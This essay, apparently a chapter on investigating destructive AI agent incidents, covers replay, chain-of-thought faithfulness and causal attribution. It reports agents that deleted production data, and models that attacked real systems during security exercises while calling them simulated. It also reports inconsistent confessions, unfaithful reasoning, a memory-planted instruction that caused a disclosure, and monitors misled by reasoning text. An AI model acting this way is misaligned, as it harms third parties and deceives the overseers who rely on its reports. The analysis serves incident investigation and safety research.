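
### From failed tasks to destructive incidents

Benchmarks measure whether the agent completed its task. In the invented incident it did, since the migration succeeded and appeared in the status table. A benchmark that checked only for the migration would count the run as a success and give no reason to look for a decisive step. An investigator therefore has to define the outcome as a specific harm, such as "the production data is unrecoverable".

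With that outcome, the point of no return is easier to establish than in most failed tasks. Naagarajan and Streif distinguish omissions, where the agent stops too early, from harmful actions, which put the goal out of reach. Destructive incidents belong to the second group. An investigator with a copy of the original environment can run the recorded commands one at a time and check after each whether the data can still be recovered. In the invented incident, the data would become unrecoverable at step 9, and the investigator could find that step without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

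Finding where the agent first went wrong remains difficult. Shah notes that the agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that executes it. A harmful incident may also have more possible corrections than a failed task, each sufficient on its own, because an agent can avoid doing harm by stopping. Stopping to ask the developer at any point from step 4 to step 9, before the reset ran, would have saved the data.

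*OpenClawBench* (2026) tells annotators to mark the earliest step where an intervention could plausibly have prevented the problem. That step is useful for deciding where to put a safeguard, but the agent may not have made an error by then.

An incident may originate outside the agent's own decisions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), one of the few benchmarks that include unsafe actions, gives an example in which an agent disclosed information because of an instruction stored in its memory. The tool calls between the instruction and the disclosure only carried the instruction out. A search limited to the agent's decisions would miss such a cause.

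An investigator can use a model to suggest candidate steps, as long as somebody tests them. For the invented incident, the report should name both step 6, the earliest clear error that the agent never corrected, and step 9, the point of no return. The two steps lead to different repairs. Step 6 is a reason to give agents a more reliable way to identify the environment, and step 9 is a reason to require approval before a reset.

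## How far to trust the agent's own explanation

In the chain of thought at step 6 of the invented incident, the agent justifies the reset by saying that the database must be fresh because the status table was empty. An investigator still has to decide whether that reason led to the reset. Agents write a lot about why they act, and anyone with access to the session can ask for more. How far to trust these explanations depends on when the model wrote them and what it was responding to.

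### Three kinds of testimony

Reasoning text, such as the inference at step 6, can influence the next action because the model generates each word from the text before it.

An investigator can question the model in a later experiment by cutting the recorded trajectory at some point, inserting a question such as "Which database are you connected to?" and sampling the model's reply. If the cut comes just before step 9, the model replies without having seen the reset or its consequences. The investigator can repeat the question many times and vary its wording.

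A confession is an explanation or apology that someone prompts the agent to give after the harm. Suppose the developer discovers the loss after step 12 and writes, "You wiped production! Why did you ignore the warnings?" The agent may well apologise for ignoring the warnings in its hurry to finish, even though the trajectory contains no warnings, only an error message about existing tables, and no sign of hurry. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also a confession in this sense.

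### Why confessions are the weakest evidence

A model answers "Why did you do that?" the way it answers any other prompt, by producing text that plausibly follows from its context. By then the context includes the outcome, the user's anger and often a suggested motive. The model has no separate record of its reasons. In an unbroken session it can still draw on its earlier internal activations, so it could in principle have some insight into its own processing, but its answer need not be based on that insight.

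Models can also work backwards from a conclusion. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic's researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, which the researchers could see in the computations but not in the text. An agent's confession may be produced the same way, because the user has already supplied the conclusion that the agent did wrong.

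In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises, although their instructions said they had no internet access. In one incident, an internal research model had decided that the real internet was a replica. The researchers paused its transcript, told the model it had explained away the contrary evidence, and asked whether that was biased. The model agreed at least partly in every answer, and fully in 60% of them.

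The researchers also asked nine models about bias in three of the transcripts, most of which those models had not written. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted bias 100% of the time or close to it, although neither had taken part in any of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, asked about its own transcript, admitted bias about 23% of the time. Whether a model admits bias therefore depends heavily on which model is reading the transcript. Such an admission can be correct, but it counts as a reader's opinion of the transcript, not as a memory of the incident.

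This evidence about confessions is indirect because the researchers asked their questions partway through the runs. A furious customer's accusation is more leading than a researcher's question, so there is little reason to expect an agent to answer it better.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it answered

In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

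One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the output of each tool call, one at a time, and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. In the original chain of thought, the model clearly interpreted new evidence that way only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

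The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task and had read that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to suspect a simulation. The internal research model allows a closer comparison, because it spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be signs of a real system, against 31% in the original reasoning, which is a smaller gap in the same direction.

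Mythos 5's answers to inserted questions varied depending on when the question was inserted. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of 1,881, only about 15% did. The rate fell almost to zero after the scaffold first compacted the session, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. An investigator who asked at only one point could have concluded either that the model knew the risk or that it was unaware of it.

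The supposed audience also affected the model's answers. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% without any new evidence. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. It is also possible that the model had no settled belief and produced a new estimate each time.

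After Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the system. It said yes in 75% of samples and was unsure in the rest. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Quoted alone, the first answer would suggest that the agent acted in good faith, and the second that it knew it was trespassing. Together, they support only the conclusion that the model could work out that it lacked permission when asked where the permission came from.

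Anthropic's researchers warn that question wording affected the results. A general question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a pointed one about the real internet. The researchers used language models to grade most of the text and could not check every grade by hand, so they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. By that standard, the rise from 13% to 27% is more reliable than either figure.

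The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it investigated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what models did when they resumed the task in a simulation with what they said when asked about the same situation. Six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between what they did and what they said when the question was whether the project's maintainer was real.

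In a wider set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 2% of runs. When the researchers later asked it about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The model may have suspected a test without writing that down, but the question may equally have prompted the idea.

Järviniemi and colleagues also assessed the quality of the stated reasons, which doesn't require knowing what the model believed. They listed 15 arguments about the maintainer that didn't support the conclusion models drew from them. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.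 If the mistakes had been random, some would probably have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

### Readings of the model's internals

Anthropic also looked for evidence in the model's activations. It used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary English. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated a real environment. Anthropic also used the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. It found slightly more activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences about a simulation than in a matched control (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

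Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the template lens only scores single words. In 4% of the follow-up answers that called the actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so these descriptions may just paraphrase its text.

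The internal research model gave a similarly uncertain result. In 225 of 300 answers it wrote that it would not proceed against a target known to be real, but in 210 of those it proceeded anyway, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. It gave no reliable sign in answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped. Unless there were many such answers, a signal this rare could be missing by chance.

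### Does reasoning text reflect what drives the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. A common test is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note saying which answer an expert prefers. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found that the share of used hints the models acknowledged was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result among extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

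The invented incident may contain a hint of this kind. The developer's request mentioned the test environment, which may have led the agent to assume it was working there, whatever the status table showed. In its reasoning at step 6, the agent mentions only the table.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties of reasoning text. The text is sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model uses it to reach that answer. A rationalisation can be sufficient without being necessary, because the model may get the answer directly from the prompt. The text at step 6 is sufficient to explain the reset, but we can't tell from reading it whether it was necessary.

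Asking for a fuller explanation helps little. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 examples of a simple task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. When told to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps (17.6 on average instead of 12.3), but the measured necessity of its steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. That 1.3-point rise is smaller than the 2.2-point difference between the study's two baseline figures (14.1% and 11.9%).

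Such easy tasks may make reasoning text look worse than it is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises some research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. The long reasoning an agent writes while solving a hard technical problem therefore deserves more trust than a one-line inference like the one at step 6, which the model could have made without writing anything.

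Models can also do more and more reasoning without writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report behind these figures, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

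OpenAI has also become less optimistic about monitoring models through their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning text will find it hard to mislead anyone with it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor this way as they became more intelligent.

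### Why investigators still rely on it

After these experiments, Anthropic's researchers still trust reasoning text and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Reruns and interpretability tools don't depend on the model reporting honestly, but their results are sensitive to the setup. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify the reasoning text or the answers, since both come from the model under investigation. They also say that the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the incident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had likewise recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, while warning that some would go unnoticed.

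Experience with a kind of evidence doesn't make that evidence accurate, as Anthropic's July statement shows. A better reason to use reasoning text is that it gives researchers claims to test. They could examine the claim about a simulation because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written it down.

### Using testimony in an investigation

An investigator should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a suitable test, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For step 6, the investigator would rerun the agent with a status table that lists earlier migrations. If the agent runs the reset about as often as before, the empty table probably did not cause the reset. In a second set of reruns, the investigator could remove the words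 "test environment" from the request.

It also helps to read the commands and tool outputs first, then the reasoning in a separate pass. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. The effect was reversed for the internal research model, where the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. A human reader could likewise be misled by the reasoning or miss harm by ignoring it.

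Investigators should insert questions at several points in the trajectory, using several neutral wordings and not mentioning the outcome. They should report the exact questions and the range of answers rather than the most striking quotation. They should also state whether the reasoning text was complete or a summary.

Investigators should treat the agent's claims about events separately from its claims about motives. They can use logs to confirm that the agent ran the reset after an empty query result, but not that it panicked or was in a hurry. If the agent's account is the only support for a cause, the report should list that cause as untested.

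## Replaying a recorded run exactly

An investigator can check some claims about an incident by rerunning the agent's software and supplying every outside input from the record. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way, recording whatever came from outside the program, such as network replies, and feeding it back to reproduce the fault. *Good to Go* (2026) mentions two examples, the rr debugger and test tools that store web responses on "cassettes". With an agent, the model's output also counts as outside input, because the scaffold can't compute it.

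### How a replay works

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which component runs next. In a full replay, each of these calls returns its stored output, while the scaffold's own code runs as usual. Recording each call takes only 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes.

In the invented incident, the scaffold would start by sending the developer's request to the model. The replay program would return the stored tool call, then the stored list of files, and so on. At step 5 the scaffold would receive the same empty table and then the same mistaken inference. At step 9 it would send the reset, and the program would return the stored reply without contacting any database.

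The investigator also has to know that the scaffold took the same path as before. Chronicle counts the calls at each point, so if the record contains three model calls and the scaffold makes a fourth, the replay stops with an error. But it would not detect two calls that swapped places. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a stricter check in a system called ActiveGraph. ActiveGraph hashes each complete request to the model, including the system prompt and tool definitions, and supplies the stored answer only if the hash matches. In strict mode, it also compares the two runs event by event and reports the first difference. In the default mode, a request that doesn't match goes to the live model, so the result may no longer be a replay of the incident.

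Suppose the scaffold's maker released an update a week after the invented incident, and the new version shortens error messages. The prompt after step 7 would differ from the recorded one, so a strict replay would stop there. The investigator would need the old version of the scaffold to replay the full run.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the conditions for a reliable replay. The task, code and settings must be the same, and the scaffold must respond to the same inputs in the same way. The record must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, and the replay must check each request before answering it. Thread timing can still differ, so a fault that depends on two threads colliding may not reappear.

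### Why a model's answers vary at temperature zero

Exact replay differs from regeneration, which here means sending the recorded prompts to the model again and letting it write new answers. *NovaFabric* (2026) points out that people use "replay" for both, so investigators should specify in the incident report which one they used.

A model assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Above temperature zero, the software chooses a token partly at random. At temperature zero it always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text. It often doesn't, partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1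 gives 0.1. Each of a model's scores depends on an enormous number of additions.

The order of those additions can depend on how busy the server is. A server groups requests from different customers into batches, which are larger when more requests arrive. Kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip, may divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason that answers vary. The kernels that language models normally use to generate text return identical results for identical batches, even though parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed for the variation. The variation comes from other customers' requests, which a customer can't see or control.

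Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses were 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. A tiny difference in rounding changes which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but after that the model is continuing a different text. In the invented incident, running the reset and asking the developer a question could have had almost equal scores just before step 9.

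Answers can vary even when a server handles one request at a time. An agent resends its growing transcript at every step, and servers save work by reusing their calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks with tools, at temperature zero. Repeated runs matched in every token when the server did not reuse calculations. When it did, a small open model's output differed from its output without reuse in 37.4% of the tasks, and in 82.5% when the model was compressed to four bits per weight. Restoring the stored calculations made the runs repeatable, but those calculations are not part of the request, so an agent's log would not normally contain them.

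Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that server load and tiny numerical differences can change the routing. Its tests of OpenAI's service with fixed seeds found that answers diverged at only a few token positions. This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a chat answer, because a single changed token in a command can alter every later step. The same model, prompt and software also produce different outputs on different graphics chips, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

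A replay may also differ from the recorded run because the provider changed the model without telling anyone. Vilhuber's *Randomness in large language models* (2026) lists silent updates among the sources of variation and concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a commercial provider's interface. A scaffold update can also change the results by rewording the system prompt. Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting, so an investigator may be unable to request temperature zero.

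### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

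Developers of inference engines, the software that runs models on servers, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows the SGLang engine by 34% on average, and recommends it mainly for debugging. SGLang can repeat an answer even above temperature zero, by deriving its random choices from a seed attached to each request. The mode's first version did not support mixture-of-experts models. By late 2026, another open engine, vLLM, had a batch-invariant mode that its developers had tested on several such models, including DeepSeek-R1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta and warns that it may reduce performance.

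A request that needs repeatable output can slow the others in its batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one such request to ten ordinary ones forced the whole batch to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. Most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape, so *CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping those kernels and controlling the shape by scheduling and padding requests.

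A server in batch-invariant mode gives answers that match each other, but they may not match an answer it produced last month with ordinary kernels in an unrecorded batch. Customers of closed models usually can't turn the mode on anyway. Replaying an incident exactly therefore depends on stored outputs.

### Restoring the environment

A full replay takes every tool result from the record, so it needs no files or databases. Investigators do need them if they want to run a tool again, for example to find out which tables the reset erased.

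An exact replay needs more than a copy of the code. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent was paused partway through a repair that depended on a database, and new agents continued from different copies of its work. Agents that received only the code changes finished the repair in none of five attempts, no better than agents that started from scratch. Agents that received a snapshot of the full machine finished in four of five, and the fifth failed because the agent overlooked a migration it still had to apply. In the invented incident, the project's code history would likewise restore the migration script but not the status table.

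Some snapshot tools also save the memory of running programs. *Planarian* (2026) combines a copy of the agent's running processes with a copy of its files. In tests reported in *DeltaBox* (2026), two existing systems took only about a second to save a complete sandbox. However, *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that a snapshot doesn't include anything outside the sandbox. The invented company's production database ran on a separate server, so a snapshot of the agent's machine would include the credential but none of the customers' data.

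A snapshot can also omit something small that affects the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed sequence of actions instead of a model. Restored copies of the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the snapshots included that position, every copy matched the original. Comparing two restored copies would have missed the problem, and so would checking the final score, which was the same every time.

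Whether a replay matches the original run depends on what is compared. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They counted a replay as a match only if it produced the same printed output, database changes and test result. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. In 25 of the 29 original mismatches, the first difference was only in text about when a login token expired, and 24 of those runs still reached the same final database and test result. The other four mismatches printed the same output but left different data behind.

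Even a run that passed all three checks could differ in a way they missed. In one case, repeated logins produced the same token under one setting and different tokens under the other. Liu and Lu added a command that logged out with the latest token, then tried to use the first token again. The first token still worked only where the tokens were different. An investigator therefore has to check more before continuing a run from a restored state than when only confirming how the run ended.

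The clock causes similar trouble. If the scaffold checks whether a credential has expired, a replay next month may stop at step 4 although the original run did not. ActiveGraph's rules require the agent's code to take the time from the recorded event. Other people's actions are harder to restore. If a colleague changed the database during the run, the record shows the results the agent received but may not show who changed the data. *Proof of Execution* (2026) therefore claims only that a replay is consistent with its own record, not that the outside world is still as it was.

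Some tools can't be called again because the call would make a payment or the database no longer exists, so the investigator needs to simulate them. A fixed list of stored replies works while the agent makes the same requests, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that it fails once the agent asks for something else. A simulation can answer new requests, but only with what its builder knew. If someone rebuilt the invented company's database with the current migration tool, the status table would be full at step 5, and the replay would not include the evidence that misled the agent.

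### What an exact replay can prove

Suppose the developer insists that the credential at step 4 led to the test server. The investigator can take the recorded tool call and run the real connection code on an isolated machine, with the original configuration file and a dummy server that records the address the code tries to reach. If that is the production address, the agent was wrong at step 6 about which server it was connected to. If the file contains a server's name rather than its numerical address, the investigator also needs to know which address the name pointed to on the day of the run.

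A replay can also expose faults in the scaffold, because it rebuilds the text the model received at each step. It can show that the scaffold cut off an error message, or that it lost an instruction during compaction, which is how Yue explained the deleted emails.

Replay can also test whether a guard would have stopped the recorded action. In Chawla and Koul's method, cut-point replay, the model's recorded request stays fixed while the tool runs new code. They tried it on six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file, adding a check before each harmful action. In all six, the old code failed the test and the guarded code passed. When a test replayed every stored result instead, both versions failed because the guard's code never ran. The incidents had only three steps each and used simulated models, so the results show that the method works but not how well it handles a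 long run.

For the invented incident, the investigator could add a rule that blocks any command containing "DROP", the usual database instruction for deleting a table. If the documented reset is a script with a harmless name, the replay would show that the rule fails to block it. This test needs a sandbox, because any tool that runs live could repeat the damage. It also covers only one command. If the rule blocked the reset, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done next, and it might have looked for another way to empty the database.

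A replay can't explain why the model chose the reset or show how likely that choice was, because it reads the choice from the recording instead of running the model. Chawla and Koul replayed their incidents 20 times and found no differences, as expected with no model involved. If an investigator replayed the invented incident 1,000 times, the agent would run the reset every time, even if it would normally have stopped to ask the developer in nine runs out of ten.

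Repeatable inference has the same limitation. At temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels, a model always makes the same choice even when the top options are almost equally likely, so rerunning it doesn't show how close they were. To find out whether the agent would usually have stopped, investigators need to sample new continuations from the same point.

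## What "but for" means when the agent's behaviour is random

Sampling an agent again from the same point gives an investigator a rate, such as 62 deletions in 100 reruns. But the company that lost its data usually wants to know whether a particular factor caused the one deletion that happened. The traditional tool for answering this is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

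Robertson (2009) sets out the steps courts follow to apply the test. They imagine that the defendant behaved properly, "changing nothing else", and ask whether the injury would probably still have happened. An investigator can do the same with the invented incident. If the configuration file had held no production credential, the agent could not have connected to the production database, so the credential is a but-for cause. The status result at step 5 is harder to judge, because an agent that reads a different result may write different reasoning and choose different commands, partly at random.

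### Where the test fails

The but-for test can fail to identify a cause even when nothing is random. Suppose a scaffold runs a reset that deletes data if either of two reviewing models approves it, and both approve. If one had refused, the other's approval would still have triggered the reset. Neither approval is therefore a but-for cause of the deletion, even though the reset could not have run without at least one of them. This problem, called overdetermination, does not arise if the scaffold requires both approvals, because a single refusal would then have prevented the deletion.

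Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces an effect before another can. Suppose that the agent erases the database at 2.50 pm, and that a badly configured clean-up job would have erased it at 3 pm. The data would have been gone by the evening with or without the agent, so the agent's command fails the but-for test. But the command did erase the data, and the clean-up job had nothing left to delete. Halpern and Pearl give the legal example of two fires approaching a house. Many juries would call the fire that arrived first the actual cause, although the other would have burned the house down anyway.

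An investigator could make the test work by defining the outcome as a deletion at 2.50 pm, but then anything that affected the timing would count as a cause. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, heavy rain in April delays a forest fire from May to June. It seems wrong to say that the rain caused the fire, though it did cause the fire to happen in June.

Pre-emption may also occur in an agent's reasoning. In the invented incident, the error at step 7 might have led the agent to perform the reset even if the status table had not been empty.

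### Necessary elements and structural equations

*Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) developed a weaker test from earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set", a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of existing conditions that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. In the example of the two reviewing models, one such set contains the agent's reset command, the credential and the first approval. The command and credential would not be enough without an approval, so the first approval is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2024) still argues for NESS over the but-for test, which it describes as dominant in modern philosophy, law and economics.

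NESS handles pre-emption less easily, because the clean-up job and its wrong settings also look sufficient for the data to be gone by the evening. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a similar case, in which someone shoots a victim who has already taken poison, and objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) defines it with equations, and treats causation as a chain in which each event is a necessary element of a sufficient set for the next. A chain from the clean-up job to the data loss would have to include the job deleting the tables, and it deleted none.

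Halpern and Pearl also use equations, one for each variable in a model of the incident. With two reviewing models, the equation for the reset says that it runs if the first approves or the second does. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. The outcome depends on the factor, either as things were or after the investigator sets some other variables to different values. These settings must not interfere with the process that led from the factor to the outcome. To check this, the investigator keeps the factor in place, applies any of the new settings and returns any of the intermediate variables to their actual values. The outcome must still occur.
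3. The cause contains no unnecessary parts.

The investigator tests the first approval by setting the second to "refused". The reset still runs with the first approval in place but not without it, so the first approval is a cause. The second is a cause for the same reason. The investigator tests the clean-up job by supposing that the agent did not run the reset. The loss now seems to depend on the job. But the job deleted nothing in the actual incident, and when the investigator sets that variable back to its actual value, the data survives even though the job ran. The job therefore fails the second condition, while the agent's reset passes all three.

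This reasoning works only because the model includes a variable for whether the job deleted anything. Halpern and Pearl point out that a model can't identify the cause in a case of pre-emption unless it has a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the cause. In a shooting, this could be which side the bullet entered from. For the deleted database, it could be whether the clean-up job logged that it found no tables.

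The choice of variables in a causal model affects what can count as a cause. If the model has no variable for backups, the missing backup can't be a cause, just as oxygen isn't a cause of a fire in a model where its presence is assumed. If the model has a variable for every employee who could have made a backup, each of their omissions may count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model a strength, because people can then argue about which model better represents the incident. Investigators should therefore state which variables they included.

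### When the same record allows two outcomes

In these equations, the same inputs always produce the same result. But a language model's choices are partly random, so the same record can lead to a reset in one run and a question to the developer in another. Whether the incident would have happened anyway is therefore a question of probability.

The risk difference and the probability of necessity are easy to confuse. The risk difference is p1 − p0, where p1 is the chance of harm with the record unchanged and p0 is the chance after the investigator removes the factor. It measures how much the factor raises the chance of harm. The probability of necessity concerns a single run. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines it as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm occurred.

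*The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the distinction with Ann, who has a headache. In a trial, 30% of people recovered after taking aspirin and 12% without it. Ann needs only these figures to decide whether to take aspirin. Once she has taken it and recovered, it remains uncertain whether the aspirin caused her recovery, because no trial can observe the same headache both with and without aspirin.

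The risk difference and the probability of necessity can differ greatly. Suppose a factor raises the chance of a deletion from 0.1% to 2%. The risk difference is only 1.9 percentage points, but if a deletion occurs with the factor present, the probability that the factor was necessary is at least 95%. If another factor raises the chance from 45% to 95%, the risk difference is 50 percentage points, but the probability of necessity is only between 53% and 58%, because many of those deletions would have happened anyway.

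These figures come from bounds that Tian and Pearl derived. When an experimenter sets the factor, the probability of necessity (PN) lies in this range:

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

No experiment of this kind can narrow the range without a further assumption. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how knowledge of the causal structure can sometimes provide that assumption.

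### 62 deletions in 100, or 8

Suppose an investigator reruns the invented incident starting at step 6, the first step after the agent reads the status result. In 100 reruns with the record unchanged, the agent erases the production data 62 times. The investigator then edits the status result so that it names the environment as production, and in another 100 reruns the agent erases the data 8 times.

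The risk difference is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. The formula for the upper bound gives 0.92 / 0.62, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1.

Suppose the random draws in each run would be the same whichever status result the agent read. Each run then belongs to one of four types, depending on whether it would end in a deletion under each result. The experiment gives only a range because it shows how many runs end in a deletion under each result, but not how many runs belong to each type. The table shows three ways to divide 100 runs among the types, all of which fit the data equally well.

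| Type of run | Most overlap | Independent luck | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the data with either result | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Erases the data only with the original result | 54 | 57 | 62 |
| Erases the data only with the edited result | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Never erases the data | 38 | 35 | 30 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1 |

Only 8 runs erased the data with the edited result, so at most 8 can be of the type that erases it either way. At least 54 of the 62 deletions therefore depended on the original result.

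If naming the environment never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened, the third row is zero and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.87. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and the lower bound does not depend on it. The assumption is plausible here but not certain, because the edited result might lead a few runs to the same reset by a different route.

It also depends on the original run being a typical member of the unchanged group. That would be false if the provider had updated the model since the incident, or if the agent had seen something that the record omits. Tian and Pearl show that a sound experiment can mislead when it covers the wrong cases. In their invented lawsuit, a drug trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 14 without, which alone suggests a probability of necessity of 0.125. But among patients who chose for themselves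 whether to take it, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of figures gives a probability of 1 for a user who died, because the terminally ill had avoided the drug, so the people who chose to take it were unlike the patients in the trial.

"Without the factor" also needs a definition. The 8% rate applies when the status result names the environment. A status result that lists earlier migrations might give a different rate, and so a different probability of necessity.

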